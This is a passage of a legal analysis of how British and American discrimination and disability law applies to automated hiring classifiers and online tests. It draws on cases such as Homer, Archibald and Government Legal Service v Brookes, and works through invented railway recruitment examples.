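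An employer that wants only to save money has no legitimate aim. It could not, for example, pay part-timers less per hour simply because that is cheaper. But an employer's need to live within its budget can be legitimate, as agediscrimination.info's *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice* (2020) explains. Lord Justice Underhill told tribunals to describe the employer's aim fairly, "looking at the total picture", and to reject it only if it amounts to nothing more than saving money. The Employment Appeal Tribunal applied his guidance in *Komeng v National Highways Ltd* (2026), a claim under the rules protecting fixed-term workers, for which the test of justification is essentially the same. A manager had not told an employee about a training course costing about £600, partly because the employee's fixed-term contract was due to end soon afterwards. The appeal tribunal accepted that the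 employer had a legitimate aim of developing its staff while spending public money sensibly.

Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications and a recruiter needs six minutes to read each one, so reading them all would take 1,000 hours. The employer's defence is weak if it says only that software costs less than recruiters, but it has a real need if it has four recruiters and must fill its training places by September. A well-advised employer can easily describe savings as something else, so this step is unlikely to stop many screening tools. The employer's case may still weaken over time. According to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Law Cases*, the court in *Heskett* accepted that a measure can be proportionate as a stopgap and become harder to justify the longer it lasts.

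### What "accuracy" is for

An employer defending a classifier will probably point to its accuracy, the share of its predictions that match known outcomes. But accuracy is useful to an employer only if the tool predicts something the employer needs to know. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) therefore connects the legitimate aim to the choice of prediction target. For example, a lender that predicts whether borrowers will repay is protecting its loans, which the courts accept as a legitimate aim.

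Employers seldom have a direct record of what they care about, such as whether someone will do the job well, so developers use a substitute, such as managers' ratings or past recruiters' decisions. If those recruiters undervalued women, a model trained on their decisions can predict their choices very accurately and still do little to find good employees. Sargeant and Magnusson give a similar example from lending, where data that are old or from another country may overstate the risk of lending to some groups.

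### Whether the means are appropriate

The tribunal in *Homer* had treated "appropriate", "necessary" and "proportionate" as interchangeable. Lady Hale corrected this, because a rule can be unsuited to its aim even if nobody can suggest a better one. Drawing on European cases, she explained that age-based pay scales do not reward experience if they apply regardless of experience. Similarly, a rule meant to make it easier to recruit young people does not serve that aim if it still applies to employees who are no longer young.

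An employer that uses a classifier has to show that it helps to select people who can do the job. Developers usually measure a classifier's performance on a test set, which is past data kept out of training. The score shows how well the classifier predicts outcomes in that data. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) warn in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that a court may accept such a score as justification even though it may not show that the system is effective in use.

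The difference has several causes. The employer has outcomes only for the people it hired. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in lending, where a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. The outcomes may also take years to arrive, by which time the job or the applicants may have changed. And recruiters may ignore the tool's advice or trust it too much, neither of which happens in a test set.

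A tool can also be highly accurate without identifying any suitable applicants. If only 5% of applicants can do a job, a tool that rejects everybody is right 95% of the time. Average accuracy can hide poor performance for a minority, as in the synthetic example from Kirat and colleagues.

The employer would get better evidence by following the people it hires, including some who scored below the cut-off. If those who scored 65 do the job as well as those who scored 75, a cut-off of 70 does not help the employer. The employer should also compare the tool with its previous method, since a model that is right 71% of the time adds little if recruiters were already right 70% of the time.

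### Whether a less harmful means would do

A rule can help to achieve an aim and still go further than is reasonably necessary, so the tribunal looks at alternatives. In *Homer*, Lady Hale suggested considering whether the employer could have accepted other qualifications or included a clause protecting staff who had joined before the change. She did not think a personal exception for Mr Homer would answer a discrimination claim, because an employer that changes a rule must change it for everyone the rule disadvantages.

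The change should also not create new discrimination. Lady Hale recalled *London Underground v Edwards*, in which new rosters for train drivers disadvantaged women because more of them were single parents. The employer could have solved the problem by making arrangements for single parents of either sex.

This affects how an employer should adjust a classifier. A lower cut-off for women would close the gap but would be direct discrimination against men. *Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Poe, 2023) goes further, arguing that tools designed to produce equal results for each group often break EU law. Poe relies on cases such as *Kalanke* (1995), in which the European court rejected a German rule that automatically gave priority to equally qualified women in areas where they were underrepresented. The argument is persuasive against tools that raise or lower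 scores according to sex, but much less so against a new cut-off for everybody, since Poe accepts that employers may remove neutral criteria that have unequal effects.

For a classifier, the alternatives include a different cut-off, a different prediction target, or a model without some of the original inputs. Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of a lender whose model uses hair length. Hair length may correlate with repayment in the data because it correlates with sex, but it has no plausible effect on whether someone repays. A postcode is harder to judge, because it may help an insurer to estimate flood risk but is weak evidence of whether a student deserves a university place.

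Developers can also use software to search for other models that predict equally well with a smaller disparity. Sargeant and Magnusson caution that finding a less discriminatory algorithm should not replace the search for less discriminatory alternatives, which may include giving up automated decisions altogether. For example, an employer might compare fifty versions of an online test without considering an interview or a work sample instead.

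Under the British test, unlike under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII, a slightly less effective alternative to the employer's rule can count against the employer, because the tribunal must also decide whether the rule's small extra benefit is worth the extra harm.

### Whether the benefit outweighs the harm

In *Bank Mellat* (2013), Lord Reed explained that proportionality always involved an overall balance as well as the search for alternatives. Lady Hale included this balance in her list in *Akerman-Livingstone*. She said that some aims cannot justify the only means of achieving them. An employer can therefore lose even if no alternative exists.

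The balance depends on what people lose. Mr Homer kept his job and existing grade but lost the extra benefits of the top grade, the most important of which was probably a larger pension. Lady Hale thought the tribunal should have compared that loss with the importance of the employer's aim. According to Brightmine, when the case went back, the tribunal found that the employer had not justified the requirement.

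When a test rejects applicants, they lose the chance to compete for the job. The size of the gap also matters, because a rule that excludes three in ten women who would otherwise pass needs a better reason than one that excludes one in fifty. The impact ratio therefore helps decide whether a disparity is justified, but no particular ratio settles the question.

Lawyers disagree about whether to welcome this flexibility. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) treats the lack of a clear-cut rule as a weakness of discrimination law. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) points out that legitimate interests and acceptable measures depend on context and on how national courts interpret the law, so any attempt to automate fairness has to deal with that complexity. Both describe the law correctly, since a developer cannot look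 up a safe ratio and a tribunal can treat a signalling job differently from a filing job.

### Section 15 and individual disabled applicants

Section 15 of the Act, on unfavourable treatment that results from a disability, uses the same standard of justification but concerns the treatment of one disabled person. She does not have to show that the employer treats other people better, or that other disabled people suffer the same disadvantage.

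*Akerman-Livingstone* was a section 15 case about a tenant with severe mental ill-health after abuse in childhood. A council had placed him in temporary housing and later offered him several permanent homes, which he refused. His psychologist said that his condition seemed likely to have played a major part in his failure to move. When the housing association sought to recover its flat, the lower courts treated his defence like a claim to respect for his home under human rights law, in which a social landlord nearly always wins. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that under section 15 the landlord would have to show that it had no less drastic way of solving the problem and that the advantages of eviction outweighed the effect on the tenant. He still lost the appeal, because later events had made eviction inevitable.

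A CV-screening tool might lower applicants' scores for gaps in employment and reject a woman who was out of work for 18 months during cancer treatment. Cancer counts as a disability under the Act, and her treatment caused the gap, so she can bring a section 15 claim. The employer must then justify rejecting her. It might argue that recent experience matters, and she could reply that a short practical exercise would have shown whether her skills were up to date.

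The employer has a defence if it did not know about the disability and could not reasonably have been expected to know. This could defeat many claims about automated screening, because staff may not have read the application. It is less clear whether the defence applies if the applicant mentioned her treatment in a CV that only the software processed. Applicants who tell the employer in advance are in a stronger position. The autistic applicant in *Government Legal Service v Brookes* (2017) had done so, and won under section 15 and two other provisions.

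### Three invented cases

A railway company recruits 300 trainee signallers a year. Five thousand men and five thousand women apply, and each takes an online test with separate cut-offs for speed and accuracy, both of which they must reach. One thousand men (20%) and 700 women (14%) pass, and the company chooses its trainees from among them after interviews. Cases A and B begin with these figures. Case C concerns a different vacancy at the same company.

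| | Men passing | Women passing | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | Likely result under section 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no other method predicts as well | 1,000 | 700 | 0.70 | Breached | May be lawful |
| B: original cut-offs | 1,000 | 700 | 0.70 | Breached | Unlawful |
| B: changed cut-offs | 920 | 780 | 0.85 | Met | Probably lawful |
| C: trivial aim, free alternative | 1,000 | 850 | 0.85 | Met | Unlawful |

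In case A, the company can show that 80% of the trainees it selects with the test go on to qualify. It has tried interviews alone, work samples and other cut-offs. The best of these would narrow the gap between men and women, but only 60% of the trainees would qualify, leaving the company with 180 new signallers a year instead of 240. Its aim of staffing the railway with people who can run it safely is clearly legitimate, and the test serves that aim better than any alternative the company has found.

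The tribunal would then weigh the extra 60 signallers against the harm to women. If women had passed at the same rate as men, 300 more of them would have reached the interview stage. It could reasonably decide for the company, but it might decide the other way if the company had no difficulty filling its posts, or if the 80% figure came from trainers who marked women down.

Case B starts with the same ratio, 0.70, but the company has run a trial. For a year it lowered the cut-off for speed and raised the one for accuracy for all applicants. The same number passed, 1,700, so interviews cost no more. They included 920 men and 780 women, which raised the ratio to 0.85. Of the trainees the company selected, 237 qualified (79%) instead of 240.

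The company would have trouble defending a return to the original cut-offs. It could argue that they produce three more signallers a year, but 80 more women would miss the interview stage each year because of a speed requirement that hardly affects who qualifies. The original cut-offs are not reasonably necessary, although the test itself may be. Eighty fewer men reach interviews under the new cut-offs, but that alone would not justify the original ones. Lord Hope observed in *Homer* that removing discrimination often has effects that seem unfair to others, and that this does not by itself justify keeping it. The new cut-offs still leave a gap, so the company might have to justify them too.

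A four-fifths test gives the same result for A and for the original cut-offs in B because it does not account for the alternatives.

In case C, a company is hiring office administrators. Its software rejects any application form that shows a gap in employment, because the spreadsheet that stores the forms has no code for time out of work. More women than men have such gaps, often because they have cared for children. The software passes 1,000 of 5,000 men and 850 of 5,000 women, so the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.85. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in 9,000 times. The House of Lords accepted in *Seymour-Smith* that a ratio of 0.89 called for justification, so a tribunal could well find a particular disadvantage here.

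The company would have to argue that it needs a spreadsheet without blank cells. A tribunal might doubt that this is a real business need. Even if the tribunal accepted the aim, the company could achieve it at no cost by adding a code for "not in work". A woman the software rejected because of an employment gap should therefore win, even though the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

### Will most machine-learning systems pass?

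Weerts and colleagues cite a prediction that most machine-learning systems "will pass the proportionality test". If so, the steps above would rarely protect anyone from a biased classifier, and a simple threshold might protect people better.

One reason for the prediction is that employers can easily name a legitimate aim. Another is that machine learning is designed to find whatever predicts the outcome, so a developer can nearly always produce evidence that the model predicts something. Regoli and colleagues point out that if any input that improves prediction counts as justified, hardly any indirect discrimination remains. They also report surveys by Albach and Wright in which 2,157 online workers mostly judged an input to be fair if it made predictions more accurate, an intuition that judges may share.

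Under British law, an accurate tool may be an appropriate means of achieving an employer's aim, but the employer must also show that the tool is reasonably necessary and worth the harm it causes. The employers in *Homer* and *Heskett* both had legitimate aims, but the first lost and the second won because of the means they chose and the circumstances in which they chose them.

Sargeant and Magnusson describe a Finnish case in which an algorithm failed in the same way. A bank's scoring system refused a man credit for online purchases. The system awarded points for characteristics such as sex, first language, age and place of residence, according to how common bad credit records were among people who shared them. It did not consider his income. A woman with his other characteristics would have received the credit. Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal accepted that checking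 creditworthiness was a legitimate aim but found the method disproportionate, because the bank could have considered his own finances. It prohibited the practice and imposed a conditional fine to enforce the ban.

The Finnish case is only limited evidence against the prediction, because the bank used protected characteristics openly, which few modern hiring tools do. A harder case would involve a model that does not use those characteristics but predicts a real outcome slightly better than its rivals. Sargeant and Magnusson found no reported UK decision on a comparable automated system, and no pass rate for classifiers can be derived from judgments in older employment cases.

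The origin of the disparity probably matters more than whether the system uses machine learning, as *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) argues. If women score lower because the model learned from biased managers, its accuracy measures agreement with those managers and does little to justify the disparity. If the model correctly predicts a difference in performance that matters for the job, as in case A, the employer has a much better chance. Case B lies between the two, since the predictions are sound but the employer uses them in a needlessly harmful way. The claim that most systems will pass is plausible for employers in case A but much less plausible for those in case B. A company that has never tried another cut-off does not know which case it is in.

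The same paper notes that victims face a barrier because the source of bias matters. A rejected applicant cannot inspect the training data or test different cut-offs. Section 136 helps her by making the employer prove its justification, but only after she has brought a claim and produced enough evidence of a disadvantage to require an answer.

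## Deciding whether a reasonable adjustment is owed under the Equality Act

An employer that has justified a test may still have to change it for one disabled applicant. In case A, the railway company could defend a test that fewer women than men passed, because no other method it had tried predicted as well who would qualify. Suppose one of its 10,000 applicants has a hand tremor. He decides as quickly as anyone else but is slow with a mouse, so he misses the speed cut-off. The company may have to let him answer by voice or on an adapted keyboard, and its evidence about the other applicants does not settle whether it must.

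### The duty in sections 20 and 21

Section 20 of the *Equality Act 2010* covers three sources of disadvantage:

- a PCP, such as having to pass a timed online test;
- a physical feature, such as the stairs up to a test centre;
- the lack of an auxiliary aid, meaning equipment or help, such as a screen reader or a person who reads the questions aloud.

If any of these puts a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage compared with people who are not disabled, the employer must take reasonable steps to avoid the disadvantage or provide the aid. The Act defines "substantial" as more than minor or trivial. Under section 21, an employer that fails to take those steps discriminates against that person. It cannot argue that the failure was justified, a defence the Disability Discrimination Act 1995 originally allowed.

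Where the disadvantage concerns how information is provided, reasonable steps include providing it in an accessible format. An employer cannot make a disabled applicant pay for an adjustment, such as by charging for a braille copy of a test. Schedule 8 of the *Equality Act 2010* extends the duty to a provision, criterion or practice that someone else applies on the employer's behalf, so an employer that buys its test from a supplier still has to adjust it.

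### What makes a step reasonable

The 1995 Act, as the House of Lords set out in *Archibald v. Fife Council* (2004), required tribunals to consider how far a step would remove the disadvantage, how practicable it was, what it would cost and disrupt, how much money the employer had, and whether the employer could get outside help. The Equality Act has no such list. But the *Draft Code of Practice for services, public functions and associations* (2026), from the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, gives much the same factors as examples and adds what the organisation has already spent on adjustments. The code came into force on 5 August 2026, according to Business Wales' *Services Code of Practice comes into force* (2026), and courts must consider any relevant part of it. It does not cover employment, for which the EHRC's main code dates from 2011.

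An adjustment has to fit the disadvantage. The Court of Appeal held in *Newham Sixth Form College v Saunders* (2014) that nobody can judge whether an adjustment is reasonable without understanding the nature and extent of the disadvantage, because an excessive or inadequate step is not reasonable. The EHRC adds that an organisation cannot choose a less effective step if it could reasonably take a more effective one. An extra five minutes would help the applicant with a tremor somewhat, but if answering by voice removes the problem altogether at little cost, the railway company should offer that instead.

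Cost counts for more when the organisation is small. In the EHRC's example, a large shopping centre would probably have to provide a sensory room, a quiet space for people with conditions such as autism, but a precinct of independent traders might not. What is reasonable also changes over time. In another EHRC example, a library rejects text-to-speech software because it is expensive and works badly. By the time the library replaces its computers, the software is good and affordable, so the library should install it.

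The court or tribunal decides for itself whether a step was reasonable, as it does with proportionality, but it weighs different things. An employer justifying a test has to defend a rule that affects thousands of people, while one resisting an adjustment has to explain why it could not reasonably do something different for one of them. The railway company could probably refuse to drop the speed requirement for the applicant with a tremor, because signallers have to act quickly, but it would find it hard to explain why they need to use a mouse to do so.

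### More favourable treatment

Mrs Archibald swept roads for Fife Council. In 1999 a rare complication during minor surgery left her almost unable to walk. She could still do office work, so the council retrained her, kept her on for much longer than usual and automatically shortlisted her for vacancies. She applied for more than 100 posts, all on a slightly higher grade than road sweeping. Council policy required anyone moving to a higher grade to win a competitive interview. She never succeeded, which she blamed on interviewers who could not see past her background as a road sweeper. The council dismissed her in March 2001.

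She argued that the council should have moved her into a job she could do without a competitive interview. The employment tribunal rejected this because, under a provision of the 1995 Act, employers did not have to treat disabled people more favourably than others. But that provision began with the words "Subject to the provisions of this section", and the duty to make adjustments was in the same section. The House of Lords held that employers must treat disabled people more favourably where the duty requires it.

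Lady Hale explained why disability differs from sex and race. Under the sex discrimination legislation, men and women are "opposite sides of the same coin", so an employer that favours one discriminates against the other. The 1995 Act expected employers to cater for the differences between disabled people and others, which "necessarily entails an element of more favourable treatment". It also did not require the like-for-like comparison used in sex discrimination claims, so Mrs Archibald did not have to compare herself with other road sweepers who could not walk.

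The Lords sent the case back to the tribunal to decide whether transferring her without an interview would have been reasonable, and Lady Hale said only that it might have been. She thought it important that councils appoint people fairly and openly. She also distinguished jobs that a great many people could do, where no candidate may be obviously the best, from senior posts where fine judgements between candidates matter.

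An employer correcting a classifier cannot lower the cut-off for women alone, but it may break the law if it refuses to give a dyslexic applicant extra time or to replace her online test with a conversation. A bias test that requires the same procedure for everyone would therefore count a lawful adjustment as a fault.

### Employers and service providers

An employer owes the duty to particular disabled people, while a shop, bank or benefits office owes it to "disabled persons generally" under Schedule 2 of the *Equality Act 2010*. In recruitment, Schedule 8 calls these people "interested" disabled persons. The 1995 Act described them as disabled people who had applied or had told the employer that they might.

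| | Employer | Service provider or public body |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it must help | A particular disabled applicant or employee | Disabled people generally |
| When the duty begins | Once it knows, or should know, of the disability and the likely disadvantage | Before any disabled person asks for the service |
| Does ignorance excuse it? | Yes, if the ignorance was reasonable | No |

Lawyers call the service provider's duty anticipatory. In an example from an official note to the *Equality Act 2010*, a utility company that knows many of its customers have impaired sight must consider how to make its bills readable before anyone complains. According to the EHRC, service providers do not have to foresee every individual's needs, but they must think about the barriers that different kinds of disability create. A rule against dogs shuts out blind people who have guide dogs but not those who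 use only a white cane, so a provider has to consider both groups. Once a provider learns of a customer's particular difficulty, it may have to do more for that customer.

Two of the EHRC's examples involve processes of a kind that organisations automate. In the first, a man who needs braille keeps receiving printed letters about his benefits because the software that produces them cannot record his need. The public body may be in breach for failing to plan for people like him, even if staff send braille whenever he rings up. In the second, claimants of a disability-related benefit must describe their condition in a questionnaire. Some people with severe mental illness cannot do this accurately because they lack insight into their condition, so the official who decides the claim may have false information. A classifier trained on such questionnaires could process every answer correctly and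 still wrongly refuse these claimants.

A group comparison is more useful to a service provider than to an employer, because the provider's duty concerns the effect on people who share a kind of disability. If a bank finds that blind customers abandon its online loan form far more often than other customers do, it has evidence that it needs to act. An employer's duty is to the individual, so it may owe an adjustment to the only blind applicant it ever has.

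### *Government Legal Service v Brookes*

The Government Legal Service recruits lawyers for the civil service, and several thousand people compete each year for about 35 trainee places. In 2015 applicants first had to pass a computer-marked situational judgement test, in which they read about situations at work and chose among set responses. Ms Brookes, a law graduate with Asperger's syndrome, a form of autism, wrote to the recruiters on 26 June, before applications opened, asking to answer the same questions in short written sentences. They refused four days later. They offered her extra time, which would not have helped on this test because it had no time limit, and a guaranteed interview, but only if she passed this test and two later ones.

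She took the test in its standard form and scored 12 out of 22. The service set the pass mark at 14 after everyone had finished, so she failed. She sued, representing herself, and won at an employment tribunal in 2016. The service appealed, but the Employment Appeal Tribunal, which corrects errors of law, upheld the decision in *The Government Legal Service v Brookes* (2017).

The service disputed that the format had put Ms Brookes at a disadvantage. Its lawyer pointed out that the medical evidence was inconclusive and that some autistic people do better on multiple-choice tests. He added that too few candidates had declared autism for statistics to be reliable, and that none of the others had asked for a different format. In his view, the tribunal had assumed that she had struggled because autistic people in general may struggle.

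The tribunal had based its finding on evidence about her. A psychiatrist who had treated her since university accepted that some autistic people do well on such tests because they think logically. But both sides' experts said she fitted the profile of people who would struggle, because she had difficulty imagining hypothetical situations. The service's expert, who had never met her, said the test would have put people with Asperger's at a disadvantage. She was intelligent and had worked as a paralegal, which gave her experience of practical decisions. Her university had adjusted her final exams, and the university where she was training accepted that short written answers should replace multiple-choice questions where appropriate. Only one of the few candidates who had declared autism had passed. Nobody offered another explanation for her score.

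The tribunal admitted that nobody could be certain why she, or many other candidates, had failed, but it found on balance that she failed because of her Asperger's. The Employment Appeal Tribunal said that the tribunal did not need to go that far, because it was enough that the format made the test substantially harder for her to pass. A disabled applicant therefore does not have to prove that she would have passed with the adjustment.

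On justification, both sides accepted that testing whether candidates could make effective decisions was a legitimate aim. The service argued that the test could not be separated from the ability it measured. Its consultant said that existing trainees had supplied the answers, so the multiple-choice format could show for certain whether a candidate had the ability. Written answers would need subjective marking, cost more and be awkward to organise. The service relied on *Lowe v Cabinet Office*, in which another tribunal had found that the method of testing and the skill were effectively the same.

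The consultant's argument has the same weakness as the usual defence of a classifier trained on current staff. A match with the trainees' answers shows that a candidate responds as they did, but not that someone who responds differently to a list of options would make bad decisions at work, especially if few of those trainees were autistic. The tribunal found nothing in either expert's evidence to support the claim that autistic people lacked the judgement the job required. It accepted that running two formats was not ideal and would make candidates harder to compare, but decided that the considerations in Ms Brookes's favour outweighed this. She had asked the service only to let the few people who needed another format use it, not to scrap the test. She had given five weeks' notice before the competition closed, and was willing to wait for a later intake. The tribunal concluded that the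 service had refused "on principle rather than on practical grounds".

The tribunal found the service liable for indirect discrimination, failure to make a reasonable adjustment, and discrimination arising from disability. It awarded £860 and recommended that the service apologise in writing and review its procedures, with a view to more flexible psychometric testing. The appeal tribunal decided that the evidence supported these findings. An employer with good evidence that its format measures something the job needs could still win, as the Cabinet Office did in *Lowe*, so the judgment does not require every employer to offer written answers.

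### What a bias test could have shown

The judgment does not give the number of candidates who declared autism, only that there were few and that one passed. Suppose there were ten, and that 30% of all candidates passed. The autistic candidates' pass rate would be 10%, giving an impact ratio of 0.33, far below the four-fifths threshold. But if each of the ten had a 30% chance of passing, one or none would pass about 15% of the time, so the gap would not be statistically significant. A tester using the four-fifths rule would report a failure, while one using a significance test would report no finding. If two more of the ten had passed, the ratio would have been 1.0.

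Even so, a low ratio would have been a good reason for the service to look at the format in 2010, when it introduced psychometric testing. A reassuring ratio would have been much weaker evidence, because some autistic people do well on such tests and their results could offset the poor results of others, while Ms Brookes would have been at the same disadvantage.

The main dispute over justification was whether written answers would measure decision-making equally well. Pass rates could not have shown this, but the service could have investigated it by asking its existing trainees to take the test in both formats and checking whether the same people did well in each.

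### What an employer must find out

The Government Legal Service knew about Ms Brookes's disability because she had mentioned it when she asked for a different format. Schedule 8 excuses an employer that does not know, and could not reasonably be expected to know, that an applicant is disabled and likely to suffer the disadvantage. An employer can therefore know about the disability and still be excused. In *Ridout v T C Group* (1998), an applicant with photosensitive epilepsy came to an interview with sunglasses round her neck and remarked on the fluorescent lighting, but she never put the glasses on or said that she felt unwell. She lost because no reasonable employer would have realised that the lighting put her at a disadvantage.

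The issue arose again over an online application form in *Aecom Limited v C Mallon* (2023). Mr Mallon, who has dyspraxia, a condition that affects coordination and can make writing difficult, wanted to apply for a consultant's job at AECOM in 2018. Applicants had to create an account with a username and password, then fill in a short form. He emailed his CV with information about dyspraxia and asked in capital letters to apply orally in a five-to-ten-minute phone call. A senior HR manager emailed him several times to ask which parts of the form he found difficult. He never answered or told her that he could not create the account, and neither of them phoned the other.

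The employment tribunal decided that AECOM ought to have known what the problem was, because it should have telephoned him. It was unreasonable to expect a man who struggled to express himself in writing to explain the difficulty in an email. The Employment Appeal Tribunal found no legal error. It held that an employer must make reasonable enquiries but need not ask every possible question. An employee who refuses to cooperate may lose, as one did in *Donelien v Liberata* (2015) after she refused to let her employer contact her doctor.

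Mr Mallon eventually lost too, on a different point. AECOM had dismissed him from a similar job eight months before he applied, and its lawyers argued that he did not really want the new one. The appeal tribunal sent that question back because the first tribunal had wrongly believed the job was in a different team. On 9 July 2026 the employment tribunal found that he was not a genuine applicant, dismissed the claim and set aside its earlier judgments, including an award of £2,000 plus interest (Employment Tribunals' *Dr C Mallon v AECOM Limited* (2026)). The appeal tribunal's account of what an employer must find out did not depend on whether he was a genuine applicant.

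Many recruitment systems make such enquiries difficult. An applicant who can reach the employer only through the form that is causing her difficulty has no way to explain the problem. An employer that sends messages from an unmonitored address would struggle to show that it did all it reasonably could. A telephone number beside the first screen, answered by someone who can arrange an alternative, would cost little and would have avoided most of the dispute with Mr Mallon.

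### The five screen-reader users

In the hypothetical example, one question on the employer's test has unlabelled images as answer choices, and the timer keeps running while a screen reader reads the instructions aloud. All five applicants who used screen readers failed. The employer's duty to each of them depends on what it knew.

| Applicant | What the employer knew | Does it have to adjust the test? |
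|---|---|---|
| Asked for a version that works with a screen reader two weeks before the test | The disability and the disadvantage | Yes, before she takes the test |
| Wrote on the application form that he is blind and asked for nothing | The disability, and enough to prompt a question | Probably, because it should have asked how he would take the test |
| Emailed after failing to say that the software could not read the answers | Both, from the date of the email | Probably, if it has not yet filled the job |
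| Disclosed blindness only on an anonymous diversity form | Nothing it could connect with her | Probably not |
| Disclosed nothing | Nothing | Probably not |

Answers on a diversity form should stay out of the selection process, so a disclosure there may never reach anyone who could arrange an adjustment. Employers therefore need a separate question, with answers sent to the recruiter, about what the applicant needs in order to take the test.

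For the first applicant, the employer could add text descriptions of the images and switch off the timer, have someone read the questions to her, or assess her by telephone. She is entitled to a test she can take, but she is not guaranteed a pass. If the descriptions are poor and she still cannot answer, the employer has not done enough. If the images tested something the job involved, such as spotting defects in photographs of machine parts, the employer could argue that a version without images would no longer measure the skill. It would need better evidence than the Government Legal Service had.

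The last two applicants may still have a claim for indirect discrimination, because section 19 does not require the employer to know about anyone's disability. Once they had proved the disadvantage, the employer would have to justify using unlabelled images that it could have labelled in an afternoon. This is a good practical reason to repair the test for everyone, since the repair takes the same work for one applicant as for five and helps those who never disclosed a disability.

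If the employer does this and one of the five then passes, ten of the 50 disabled applicants will have passed instead of nine, and the impact ratio rises from 0.90 to 1.0. If all five fail the repaired test on merit, the ratio stays at 0.90. An employer that has met its duty can therefore have the same ratio as one that has ignored it.

If a bank used the same questions to decide who could open an account, it would owe all five an accessible version before any of them applied, whether or not they had mentioned their sight.

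### Limits and enforcement

A service provider does not have to take a step that would fundamentally alter its service or trade, and a public body does not have to exceed its legal powers. A bank does not have to lend without checking whether borrowers can repay, but it may have to check in another way if its scoring system cannot handle a disabled customer's circumstances. The EHRC expects few cases in which no reasonable step exists. An employer's duty is limited by what is reasonable. The Scottish government's guidance on mygov.scot, *If you do not make adjustments*, tells employers that reject an unreasonable adjustment to look for other ways to support the person.

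As with the rest of the Act, the disabled person normally has to enforce the duty herself. But once she has shown a substantial disadvantage and suggested the broad nature of an adjustment, the organisation must prove that the adjustment would not be reasonable. She does not need a technical specification, so an applicant could suggest "a version that my screen reader can read" without knowing how the supplier built the test. She can also propose the adjustment for the first time during the litigation.

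Even so, few people will think it worth suing for sums like £860. Mr Mallon's claim over a job he sought in 2018 ended in 2026. Mrs Archibald had the backing of the Disability Rights Commission, a public body that wanted a ruling on the principle, but Ms Brookes and Mr Mallon argued their own appeals.

A successful claim also changes little outside the organisation that lost. The tribunal's recommendation in *Brookes* applied only to the Government Legal Service. In an anonymous comment under Legal Futures' report of the case, *Government lawyers discriminated against autistic student with training contract test, EAT rules* (2017), a reader with an autism diagnosis described passing other firms' reasoning tests but repeatedly failing their situational judgement tests. One comment is weak evidence of how common this is, but those firms had no judgment against them and would owe an adjustment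 only to applicants whose difficulty they knew about or should have discovered.

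## Deciding whether an accommodation is owed under the ADA

Ms Brookes won because a British tribunal thought the Government Legal Service should have let her answer a multiple-choice test in her own words. An American who asked a private employer for the same change would rely on Title I of the ADA. Claims against the federal government fall under a separate disability statute. The court would decide whether she could do the job, whether the change was reasonable and whether it would cause the employer undue hardship. She could also claim that the test had unlawfully screened her out, even if she had never asked for an accommodation.

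### Essential functions

Title I protects people who can perform the essential functions of a job, with or without a reasonable accommodation. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 12111. Definitions*, a court must consider the employer's judgement about which functions are essential. A job description that the employer wrote before advertising or interviewing is evidence of those functions, but is not conclusive.

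In *Kauffman v. Petersen Health Care*, a nursing-home hairdresser had an operation, and her employer then disputed whether she could keep her job without pushing residents' wheelchairs. The trial judge treated the pushing as essential, however little time it took. A federal appeals court disagreed and sent the case back. According to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2014), the court reasoned that a task is not essential if it is such a small part of the job that the employer could give it to other staff at negligible cost. An employer that builds a screening tool from a job description could easily make the same mistake. If the description mentions lifting that takes ten minutes a week, a tool that rejects everyone who cannot lift will reject qualified people.

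### Reasonable accommodation and undue hardship

The statute's examples of accommodations include new equipment, changed schedules, readers, interpreters and "modifications of examinations", so an applicant who wants a different version of a test is asking for something Congress had in mind. The EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance on Reasonable Accommodation and Undue Hardship under the ADA* (2002) adds that the change must be effective, which for an applicant means giving her an equal opportunity to be considered. In one of its examples, a cashier who tires easily because of lupus asks for a stool. The request is reasonable because she can do the work just as well sitting down.

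An employer does not have to remove an essential function or lower a production standard that it applies to everyone, but it may have to help a disabled person meet the standard. If a call centre requires 12 calls an hour, it can keep that figure for an employee with poor sight, but it may have to buy the software that lets her reach it. It does not have to buy things she also uses outside work, such as glasses or a wheelchair.

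The employer can refuse an accommodation that would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense. The statute lists four groups of factors:

- the nature and cost of the accommodation;
- the finances and staff numbers of the workplace concerned, and the effect on its operations;
- the finances, size and locations of the employer as a whole;
- the kind of business it runs, including how its workforce is organised and how the workplace relates to the rest.

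A shop with six staff that belongs to a national chain cannot claim undue hardship based only on its own revenue when an applicant needs a sign-language interpreter for an assessment. The EEOC also counts disruption and changes that would fundamentally alter the business as hardship. But rejecting a qualified applicant because she would need an accommodation is itself discrimination under the U.S. Code's *§ 12112. Discrimination*.

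### Rules for tests

Under the screen-out rule, an employer can defend a test that excludes a disabled person by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Under section 12113 of the Code, the employer must also show that a reasonable accommodation would not have enabled the person to perform as required. An employer with excellent evidence that its test predicts good work can therefore still lose if the applicant would have met the standard with a reasonable accommodation.

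Under a separate rule, if an applicant's disability impairs sensory, manual or speaking skills, the employer must choose and run its tests so that the results reflect the ability they are supposed to measure and not the impairment. The railway applicant with a hand tremor could rely on this rule, because a timed test answered with a mouse partly measures how steady his hand is. A blind applicant whose screen reader cannot describe the answer choices could also rely on it.

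The accuracy rule does not apply when the impaired skill is the one the test is meant to measure, as in a test of manual dexterity for a watch repairer. It would probably not help Ms Brookes either, since she had difficulty imagining hypothetical situations. She would have to rely on the duty to accommodate and the screen-out rule, which both cover every kind of disability.

### Working out what the applicant needs

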